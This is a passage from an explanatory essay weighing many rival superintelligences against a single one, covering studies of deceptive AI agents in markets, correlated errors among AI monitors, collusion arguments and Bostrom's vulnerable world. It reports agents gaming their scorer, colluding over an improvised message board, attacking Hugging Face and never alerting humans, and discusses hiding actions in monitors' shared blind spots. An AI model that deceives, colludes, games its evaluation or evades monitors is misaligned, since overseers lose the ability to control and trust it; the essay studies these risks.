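| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

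Five of the six rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

The paper's headline figures, such as a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, look larger than those in the table because they are relative to a low starting point. The effects were also less consistent when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results suggest that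 competition for approval often makes small models a little less truthful, and that the size of the effect depends on the audience.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found much more deception among AI agents bidding for contracts. Each bidder knew its own true abilities, but the client saw only what the bidders said. After one session, the agents reflected on what had happened and rewrote their strategies. GPT-5, which had no instructions about deception, increased its share of winning bids from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

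Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which goes beyond their evidence. Each agent revised its strategy only once, and no population of agents competed over generations. Even before revising its strategy, GPT-5 told at least one falsehood in 94 per cent of sessions. Agents steered towards honesty also often won, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid. But even these "honest" agents made deceptive claims in about 40 per cent of their turns, and their strategies transferred less well to new contracts. Most importantly, the client never found out whether the winner could do the work, whereas a real-world bidder that promised the impossible would eventually have to deliver.

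### Changing the rules of the market

Repeated dealings can make a market work better without stopping sellers from cheating. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers knew more than their AI customers about what the customers needed. The market broke down when they dealt with each other only once and sellers weren't liable for cheating. It worked much better over several rounds because prices fell and customers came back, but sellers still cheated often, and customers didn't punish them enough to stop it.

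Honest agents can still do well. *MemeEconomy* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents invest in internet memes. It reports that every model tested chose harmful memes substantially more often when the agents believed their survival was at stake, yet the more ethical agents earned higher returns overall. This counts against the idea that competition always rewards bad conduct. It also suggests that agents under pressure may behave badly even when doing so doesn't raise their returns. Removing harmful memes and penalising their investors did not deter those investors in later rounds.

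*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closest to testing Bostrom's remedy of changing what competition rewards. In its simulated online shop, a reputation system combined with warrants, a kind of guarantee behind a seller's claims, cut deception to almost nothing when sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts. During a price war, when the pressure came directly from competitors, deception returned to about the level found with reputation alone. These sellers also had a platform above them to set the rules, which rival superintelligent powers would not have.

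## Do rival AIs keep one another in check?

Rival superintelligent powers would have to make and enforce any rules themselves. Many people who favour a multipolar future think this could work. If each power has the means and the motive to stop the others from going too far, people don't have to trust any single one of them.

### Ambition against ambition

James Madison made this argument for human governments in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), which defended the division of power in the proposed American constitution. He didn't expect politicians to be virtuous, so he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch needed the legal means to resist the others, and its officials needed a personal motive to do so.

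Madison also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, so that it would have a will of its own. And he wanted society to contain so many different interests that a majority would seldom combine for an unjust purpose. By the same reasoning, rival AIs mustn't all have the same flaws or combine against everyone else. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee either condition.

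The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam makes a recent AI version of the argument in *Plural AI* (2026). He thinks competition between several companies is much safer than one dominant laboratory, and that open models increase safety further. He argues that if almost everyone has powerful AI, defenders can use it to secure their own systems, and AI developers can "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt quickly, but thinks software defenders have the advantage in the long term.

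In an essay that contrasts a singleton with a plural world, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want to concentrate power. He says the fear of tyranny rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. One reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

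Much of this disagreement is about what kind of technology AI is. Naam compares it to the printing press, and says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. People can answer a bad pamphlet with a better one. If AI is more like pathogen research, having many responsible developers may not be enough, because responsible laboratories can't recall a pathogen that another laboratory has released.

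Part of Duettmann's case in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* is that an AI could fool a single organisation more easily than a whole ecosystem, because the organisation would probably spend less on attacking its own systems to find their faults. Duettmann also wants checks inside the computer, and gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs. Mathematical proofs show that the components stay separate, so an intruder who takes over one can't use it to take over the rest. This kind of check works regardless of the components' goals, which is an advantage over relying on rivals' motives. Duettmann acknowledges that a multipolar world would also give many more actors access to dangerous biotechnology and cyberattacks, and that any of them might attempt a takeover.

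In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. A community that can protect itself has less need of a friendly AI to restrain a hostile one. The programme depends on defence being affordable, which it may not be against biological weapons.

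In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin added an emergency measure under which large-scale AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. Withholding permission could cut the world's computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a particular rival's chips.

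### Noticing, resisting and cutting off

These proposals combine three ways of checking a rival. Other powers can detect its misconduct, resist it by force or defence, or deny it resources such as chips, electricity and money. Having more powers makes some of these easier and others harder.

It may be enough for one power to notice that a rival is preparing an attack. If ten powers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 99.9 per cent.

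Denying a rival AI resources requires nearly every supplier to take part, because if nine suppliers refuse to sell it chips, it can still buy them from the tenth. If each of ten suppliers has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is about 35 per cent, and it falls further with more suppliers.

Resistance depends on the combined strength of those who join in. Suppose a rogue AI has 30 per cent of the world's computing power and nine others share the rest equally. At least four of the nine have to act together to outmatch it, and each would prefer to leave the burden to the others. They also need time to organise, which they won't have if the rogue can disable them in a single attack.

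All three mechanisms also depend on the rivals' motives. Two misaligned AIs could keep each other in check while both ignored human interests, because each may watch its rival closely for signs of an attack without caring what that rival does to people. Madison's branches of government protect citizens partly because voters can remove the officials who run them.

### One aligned AI in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore focus on how many AIs would be on our side. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a safe outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be aligned, and those AIs can act as our advocates. They conclude that humanity probably has a better chance with a large population than with a single winner, as long as lasting conflict between the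 AIs is unlikely.

The argument depends on how many advocates we need. Its claim is that a "critical mass" might be enough even if most AIs were misaligned, but it gives no figure for that mass. The table shows the chance of reaching three possible thresholds if each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

| Number of AIs | At least one aligned | At least a fifth aligned | More than half aligned |
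|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one aligned AI is enough for a good outcome, more AIs are always better. If a fifth of them must be aligned, a few AIs are better than one, but a hundred are much worse, because only about ten will be aligned. If a majority must be aligned, a single AI offers the best chance. A large population makes the aligned share more predictable, which helps only if that share is large enough.

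With better alignment methods, many AIs would be safer than one by the same arithmetic. If each AI had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a single winner would be misaligned 10 per cent of the time, while five AIs would lack an aligned majority only 1 per cent of the time. The case for a multipolar future is therefore strongest when alignment usually works but sometimes fails.

All of these figures assume that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that every developer uses the same training method, which has a 10 per cent chance of working. Then there is a 10 per cent chance that all the AIs are aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none are. Every figure in the table becomes 10 per cent, and a population of any size is no safer than a single winner. It may be more dangerous, because misaligned AIs could also fight each other.

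Reality is probably somewhere in between. If twenty AIs came from four independent training methods, and all AIs trained by the same method turned out the same, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 34 per cent instead of 88. Adding a fifth method would raise it to 41 per cent, while adding a thousand more copies of existing models would not change it. Copies can still develop different goals because of their instructions and memories, but this could make an aligned model misaligned as easily as the reverse.

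### Ten monitors with the same blind spot

Shared flaws also weaken detection. Suppose ten AI monitors each miss 10 per cent of the faults in another AI's work. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only one fault in ten billion.

Suppose each of ten monitors misses 10 per cent of faults. Half of those misses come from a blind spot that all ten share, and the rest are independent. At least 5 per cent of faults then get through, however many monitors with the same blind spot we add. Two monitors together miss about 5.3 per cent, and adding the other eight only reduces this to 5.0.

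Even that figure assumes that faults occur at random. An AI trying to hide something could choose a method in the monitors' blind spot, and all ten would then miss every attempt. It might know where the blind spot is if its training was similar to theirs.

There is good evidence that language models share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models in one dataset, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models in another dataset, which had more options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

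Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. If this continues, rivals could become less useful as checks on one another as their capabilities improve.

The shared errors also affected how models judged each other. A model marking another's answers gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This was especially true for models from the same company, so a developer that uses its best model to check its weaker ones should expect inflated scores. Models more accurate than the judge got too little credit, because the judge marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

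In a simulation of hiring, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms use language models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap. Still, an applicant whom one model rejects can't count on another model to disagree.

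Combining models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

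The last figure is more encouraging for detection than for voting, because a single dissenting monitor can raise an alarm. Someone then has to check whether the alarm is genuine. If ten monitors each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless actions, and their errors were independent, about 40 per cent of harmless actions would set off at least one alarm.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it examined got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, or about 1.3 per cent. In some cases where nearly all the models chose the same answer, however, the mistake was in the test, so agreement between models can indicate an error in the answer key as well as a shared misconception.

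These tests measure mistakes on exam questions, where models may choose the same wrong answer because it is more plausible than the others. Two models could share many such mistakes and still have different goals. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that AIs monitoring one another would miss the same problems than that they would share misaligned goals, though similar training could produce both.

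### When agents found one another

A real incident gives some evidence about whether AI agents restrain each other. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages. Within five days they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

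Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped to learn how to fool the system that would score them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Tens of thousands of other agents did not take part, but they can't be counted as having refused, because most of them probably never found the board.

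METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven sought access to the scoring system or information about it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would be useful to others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances.

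A few agents showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. So agents could check each other by objecting, but they seldom did. Many knew that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did.

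METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it but didn't, for reasons that included thinking it wasn't their job and seeing no way to do it. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. So either each agent's chance was far below 1 per cent, or their choices weren't independent.

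It isn't surprising that the AIs behaved alike, since about 95 per cent were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They all worked for the same company and had much the same aim, so they weren't rivals in the way two hostile governments' AIs would be. The incident is strong evidence against relying on copies of a model to police one another, but much weaker evidence about AIs from competing powers.

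Training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. Its report on the incident says some agents learned during training to improvise other channels, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. Difficult tasks made it worse. The 22 per cent of test tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

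Detection achieved little without a response. According to OpenAI, on 27 June one of its security tools flagged earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. In July, Hugging Face, a separate company with its own reasons to stop the intrusion, locked the agents out. This fits Madison's view that a check needs an independent will, although many of the agents had already stopped running by then.

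A related model can still be a useful monitor if it is assigned that task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave records of the incident to the reviewing model it uses in some of its products, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company hadn't been using that reviewer in the tests.

METR had a less reassuring experience. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of the model had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had put a harmless-looking label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and Sol's analysis didn't make the deception clear. A second AI analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no case in which Sol had lied to it, but couldn't rule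 out that it had.

### Would misaligned AIs side with each other?

Rival AIs might also notice a shared flaw or a human mistake and choose to exploit it together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out. They could reason about one another's code well enough to trust a deal, but people couldn't take part because they wouldn't understand the code. Any plan to play the AIs off against each other would then fail once they were capable enough.

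Even if rival AIs all lacked concern for people, they could collude against humans only if they could communicate without anyone stopping them and none of them had more to gain by informing on the others. They would also have to trust each other not to turn on one another afterwards. Once humans had lost power, the AIs would still be rivals, and the weakest might expect to be the next victim. It would therefore have a reason to help humans keep power, unless the stronger AIs could bind themselves to spare it.

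Eric Drexler had already answered the general worry about collusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a few agents with long-term plans of their own. Each service does one kind of task with limited time and resources. One might design a machine, while others look for flaws in the design or test it. They needn't know about each other or remember previous jobs. If they also differ in their training and information, they have little basis for a common plan, and a single honest critic could expose any plan they did form.

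Suppose a plot involves ten AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The plot has a 35 per cent chance of staying secret. With fifty AIs, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent. But if their training leads all fifty to make the same choice, the chance is 90 per cent, the same as if only one AI were involved.

The conditions that matter to this dispute also help to explain what happened in July 2026:

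| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder | The OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | similar | varied | about 95% were one model |
| Aims | shared | separate or opposed | nearly all wanted to fool the scorer |
| Contact | private channels | none, or only channels people can read | a message board OpenAI hadn't intended |
| Dealings | repeated, with memory | brief and one-off | up to several days |
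| Informing on others | no reward or obvious route | rewarded and easy | no obvious route |

The incident shows how hard Drexler's conditions may be to maintain, though it doesn't refute him, because nearly every condition favoured collusion. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but they found each other. More capable systems would presumably be better at finding each other. Developers also have commercial reasons to build agents that remember, collaborate and work for days. Varied training won't help much if the best models keep converging on the same mistakes.

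Drexler's approach is most plausible while people still decide which systems to build, what each one can see and what it gains by exposing another. A laboratory could use it today to check its own AIs. It is much less useful when the AIs are themselves the top-level powers, because they would choose their own partners and could deal with each other for years.

Yudkowsky has that situation in mind, but his argument also assumes that such AIs could verify each other's promises, which nobody yet knows how to do for large neural networks. If the AIs learned how, they could avoid many of the wars that come from mistrust. But the same method would also let them trust each other to keep a pact against humans.

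## What is gained by having many different approaches?

Several rival powers might be better than one even if they did nothing to restrain one another, because they wouldn't all make the same mistakes. Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is that if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it.

Today, when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Foreign inventions gradually reach it, and more successful societies give its reformers something to copy. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives, and it might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent any challenge from within. A good singleton, however, could keep different societies going inside it as a precaution.

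Suppose a society has a 10 per cent chance in each generation of falling under a ruinous system. If its neighbours' influence gives it a 50 per cent chance of recovering in each later generation, it will be in ruin about 17 per cent of the time in the long run. If it has no neighbours and only a 5 per cent chance of recovering, it will be in ruin about 67 per cent of the time. To do as well as the society with neighbours, the isolated society would have to reduce its chance of falling into ruin from 10 per cent to 1 per cent per generation.

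Some of these correctives might not work among superintelligent powers. Invasion could mean a ruinous war, and people can emigrate only if their rulers let them. A neighbouring country's better example helps only if someone in the worse-run country can act on it. If a misaligned AI ran a country and nobody could remove it, conditions there could stay the same for centuries, even if its citizens knew that their neighbours lived better.

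### Learning from failure

Developers can also learn from one another's failures. If the first superintelligence takes over as soon as it exists, its makers have to align it on the first attempt. If many AIs of similar strength appear one after another, a flaw in the first needn't be permanent, because later ones will surpass it and their makers will know what went wrong.

People have solved very few hard technical problems without this kind of feedback. In 2015 almost nobody expected powerful AI to look like GPT-4, and researchers then could hardly have aligned it without seeing its weaker predecessors. The imperfect methods developers use now came from years of trial and error.

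The obvious reply is that some failures leave nobody to try again. Suppose the first attempt at a safe superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of success, and each failure teaches developers enough to raise the next attempt's chance by 10 percentage points. The chance of success within four attempts then depends on how many failures are fatal:

| Share of failures that are fatal | Chance of success within four attempts |
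|---|---|
| none | 83% |
| a quarter | 58% |
| half | 40% |
| all | 20% |

Developers also can't learn from a failure they don't notice, and an AI that hides its aims may look like a success for years. Even after a better AI arrives, a flawed one that can defend itself may remain one of the world's powers.

Learning takes time too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical world in which the events of the last hundred years happened ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasted only 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Human institutions tend to learn over lifetimes, so a very fast takeoff could remove much of the benefit of many attempts, at least for people, though AIs might still learn quickly enough.

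The same paper argues that the outcome depends on more than whether we align superintelligence. It recommends keeping advanced AI available to many parties and spreading data centres across democratic countries, mainly to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

### Dividing the future among ten value systems

Variety might also help if nobody knows which values are right. Suppose that, of ten value systems, one would use the future's resources well and the other nine would produce nothing worthwhile. A multipolar world might divide the resources equally among the ten, whereas having a singleton whose values we can't predict is more like giving everything to one of them at random.

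Either way, we can expect a tenth of the resources to go to good use on average. Which is better depends on how much value a tenth of the resources can produce:

| Value of the future grows with | Resources divided among ten | All resources to one at random |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of the share used well | 32% of the maximum | 10% on average |
| the share used well | 10% | 10% on average |
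| the square of the share used well | 1% | 10% on average |

If a good future requires only a modest share of resources to be used well, dividing them among many approaches is much better than gambling them all on one. If nearly all of them must be used well, dividing them is much worse, and the gamble offers the only real hope. If value is proportional to the resources used well, the two options are equally good.

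In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure value in a way that already accounts for risk, so risk is not an extra reason to prefer a guaranteed 10 per cent to a lottery. On their scale, the best feasible future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

The essay belongs to a series called "Better Futures", about how good the future might be if humanity survives. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. On an "easygoing" view, this would be at least half as good as any future we could achieve, so even a small share of the universe's resources would be plenty. But if value is proportional to resources, a wonderful civilisation that filled only the Milky Way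 would achieve just one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing views are probably wrong. The natural defence of such a view is that value has an upper limit, but a limit on the value of the whole universe doesn't help much. If there are vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to the resources we use. A limit on the value of humanity's own contribution could help, depending on how good and bad things combine.

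Suppose nine value systems would use their shares of the resources well and the tenth would create suffering. Good counts only up to a limit, which scores 1, and bad counts only up to a limit, which scores −1. A tenth of the resources is enough to reach either limit.

| How the view combines good and bad | Resources divided among ten | All resources to one at random |
|---|---|---|
| no limits, value proportional to resources | 0.8 | 0.8 on average |
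| subtracts the bad from the good, then applies the limits | 1 | 0.8 on average |
| applies a limit to each, then subtracts | 0 | 0.8 on average |

On the view in the last row, one cruel power cancels out everything the other nine achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count good and bad separately like this, and they suspect there is no limit to how bad things can get. If they're right, a world divided among many powers would need a way to prevent even one from causing large-scale suffering.

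They also suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on any one makes the total low. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is a half but the average product is only about 3 per cent. This makes a very good future hard to reach, but it isn't by itself a reason against dividing resources, because if each power's territory has its own five factors, a mistake in one territory doesn't affect the others. Dividing resources hurts only if one power's mistake lowers everyone's score. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, which is a serious omission if some powers might be cruel.

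### Trade between people who disagree

The number of powers would matter less if they all ended up with the same values. Some people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and pursuing it.

The essay gives a reason to doubt this. People agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and that agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of both. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could take people's thinking much further than it has gone so far, so small differences in what people value could grow large in the same way.

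If values don't converge, concentrating power makes it less likely that anyone with the right values has a say. Suppose one person in a hundred would reach the right view, and we pick rulers at random. A single ruler has a 1 per cent chance of holding it. With five rulers, the chance that at least one does is only about 5 per cent, but with a hundred it's about 63 per cent. Having a few great powers instead of one therefore helps little in this respect, unless those powers let their people disagree and act on their own views.

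A minority with good values could trade to achieve more than its own resources would allow. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to his cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

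Even opponents can trade in this way. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it, their donations would roughly cancel out, so they can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Ord notes that such trade is strikingly rare today and that almost no institutions exist to arrange it.

Superintelligent negotiators could make trade between groups with different values much more common. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups can also share the same resources. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create beings who have both. If a society of such beings were 80 per cent as good by each group's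 standards as one designed entirely for that group, both would prefer it to dividing the resources in half.

Trade is less promising between groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific. Their ideal uses of resources would probably have little in common, so a mixture might be only 10 per cent as good for each group as its ideal, and each would do better to use its own half of the resources separately. Similar groups can have less to trade than very different ones. For example, two religions that worship different gods may find it harder to strike a deal with each other than with environmentalists.

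A democratic singleton could allow moral trade too, but a majority might ban something that only a minority valued. Separate powers could each permit what they liked, but they could also threaten each other. For example, rivals could easily threaten a power that cares about animals by threatening to harm animals. Forethought warns that, on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, most of the future's value could disappear if powers spent even a small fraction of their resources carrying out threats.

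### When one actor is enough

More actors also mean more chances for someone to do something terrible. If each of ten actors has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking a catastrophic step, the chance that at least one will is 40 per cent. With a hundred actors, it is 99 per cent. If they all thought exactly alike, the chance would stay at 5 per cent, so the similarity that makes AIs poor monitors of one another would reduce this risk.

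This can happen even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth thinks the benefits are greater and goes ahead, and everyone has to live with the result. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. A real example is Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have released rabbits in Australia. He released a dozen or two in 1859, thinking they could do little harm.

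In the model, a project has a true value that nobody knows. Each actor makes its own estimate and goes ahead if that estimate is above zero. Adding actors makes the average estimate more accurate, but it also makes the highest estimate more likely to be much too high, and the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead. Suppose the project would do 1 unit of harm and the errors follow a bell curve.

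| Number of actors | Someone goes ahead, typical error of 1 | Someone goes ahead, typical error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty would do 1 unit of good but needs every power to ratify it, four well-meaning powers that each judge its value with a typical error of 1 unit would fail to agree about half the time. A multipolar world could have too many dangerous projects and too few useful treaties because one actor's mistake is enough to start a project or block a treaty.

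Actors can reduce the problem by sharing what they know, though the information may itself be dangerous. They can also hold back without communicating, if each one judges a project's value assuming that everyone else has judged it too harmful, since its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, each of two actors should go ahead only if the benefit seems to exceed the harm by about half the typical error in their estimates. With four actors, the margin should be a full typical error.

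*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects only actors who ignore their own fallibility. Superintelligent powers would presumably know about the curse, and their estimates should be better than ours. But this helps only if they share an aim. A power may correctly judge that a project is bad for the world and go ahead anyway because it would benefit.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, citing people whose independence did great good, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it's far from clear that more conformity would have improved history. People already have many reasons to conform, so a bias towards acting alone may have brought the overall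 amount of independent action closer to the right level.

The objection is strongest for ideas that others can test and abandon. A hospital that tried handwashing and found it useless could have stopped. Readers of the essay replied that new technologies increasingly have irreversible global effects, to which past experience may be a poor guide. One suggested that people think independently but act together.

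### A world that needs policing

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, and he attributes this to luck rather than good policy.

Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, governments might have tried to ban nuclear physics or confiscate all the glass. They would probably have failed, and many cities would have been destroyed.

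The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of people or more than halving the world economy for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
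- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Suppose one person in ten million is in that last group. If only a million specialists could build a certain weapon, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them wanted to use it this way. If everyone on Earth could build it, about 800 people would want to use it this way.

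A few great powers could prevent such attacks without a singleton if each policed its own territory, but all of them would have to succeed. If each of ten powers had an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping every attack, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one attack got through. Powers might also build the weapon themselves, and no domestic police force could prevent that.

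*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, says that Bostrom argues for greater state capacity. A commenter replies that Bostrom's claim is narrower. Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if, for example, a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, and that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

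Bostrom counts ideologies and the designs of institutions as technologies, so his remedy, a system of total surveillance, could itself be a black ball. A world government that adopted it to prevent a pandemic might become the bad singleton that nobody could correct.

### How many mistakes would ruin everyone?

Whether more powers make the world safer depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads and whether anyone is left to fix it.

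| Risk | Effect of more independent powers |
|---|---|
| One power adopts a ruinous economic or political system | helps, because the others survive and can offer a better example |
| An AI has a flaw that shows before it can disable its rivals | helps, because others can learn from it |
| Those in charge have the wrong values | helps if a modest share of good use is enough or if trade works |
| Someone deliberately creates suffering on a vast scale | harms if even a little suffering spoils the whole future |
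| Someone releases a pathogen or makes an irreversible change to the climate | harms, because one mistake is enough |
| One power refuses to join a treaty that needs everyone | harms, because one refusal is enough |

Suppose each power has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. A singleton's mistake would ruin everyone, whereas in a multipolar world neighbours would correct any mistake that stayed local, but some would spread to everyone. Ten powers would then be safer than one only if fewer than about one in ten of their mistakes ruined everyone. With a hundred powers, the limit would be about one in a hundred.

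## What place would humans have?

Even if many superintelligent powers kept the peace, people would live among agents that did nearly everything better. How well people lived would depend on what they could earn, what they owned and whether anyone powerful still needed them.

### Wages and horses

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs at first made a horse's work more valuable. Cars and tractors then replaced horses, and the US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. It later recovered to around 10 million because Americans had become rich enough to ride for pleasure.

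When companies can copy a machine worker cheaply, its running cost sets a ceiling on wages. Suppose an AI does an accountant's job equally well and costs $2 an hour to run. A firm that cares only about the result won't pay a human accountant more than that. If running costs halve every year, the ceiling falls to about 6 cents an hour after five years, which is too little to live on. People would then have to live on capital, on transfers from governments or charities, or on work for customers who prefer humans to do it.

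*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over most tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. As long as some tasks still need people, cheap machine labour can make those tasks more valuable. Once too few of those tasks remain to employ everyone, workers compete for them and pay drops. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe from a later collapse in pay.

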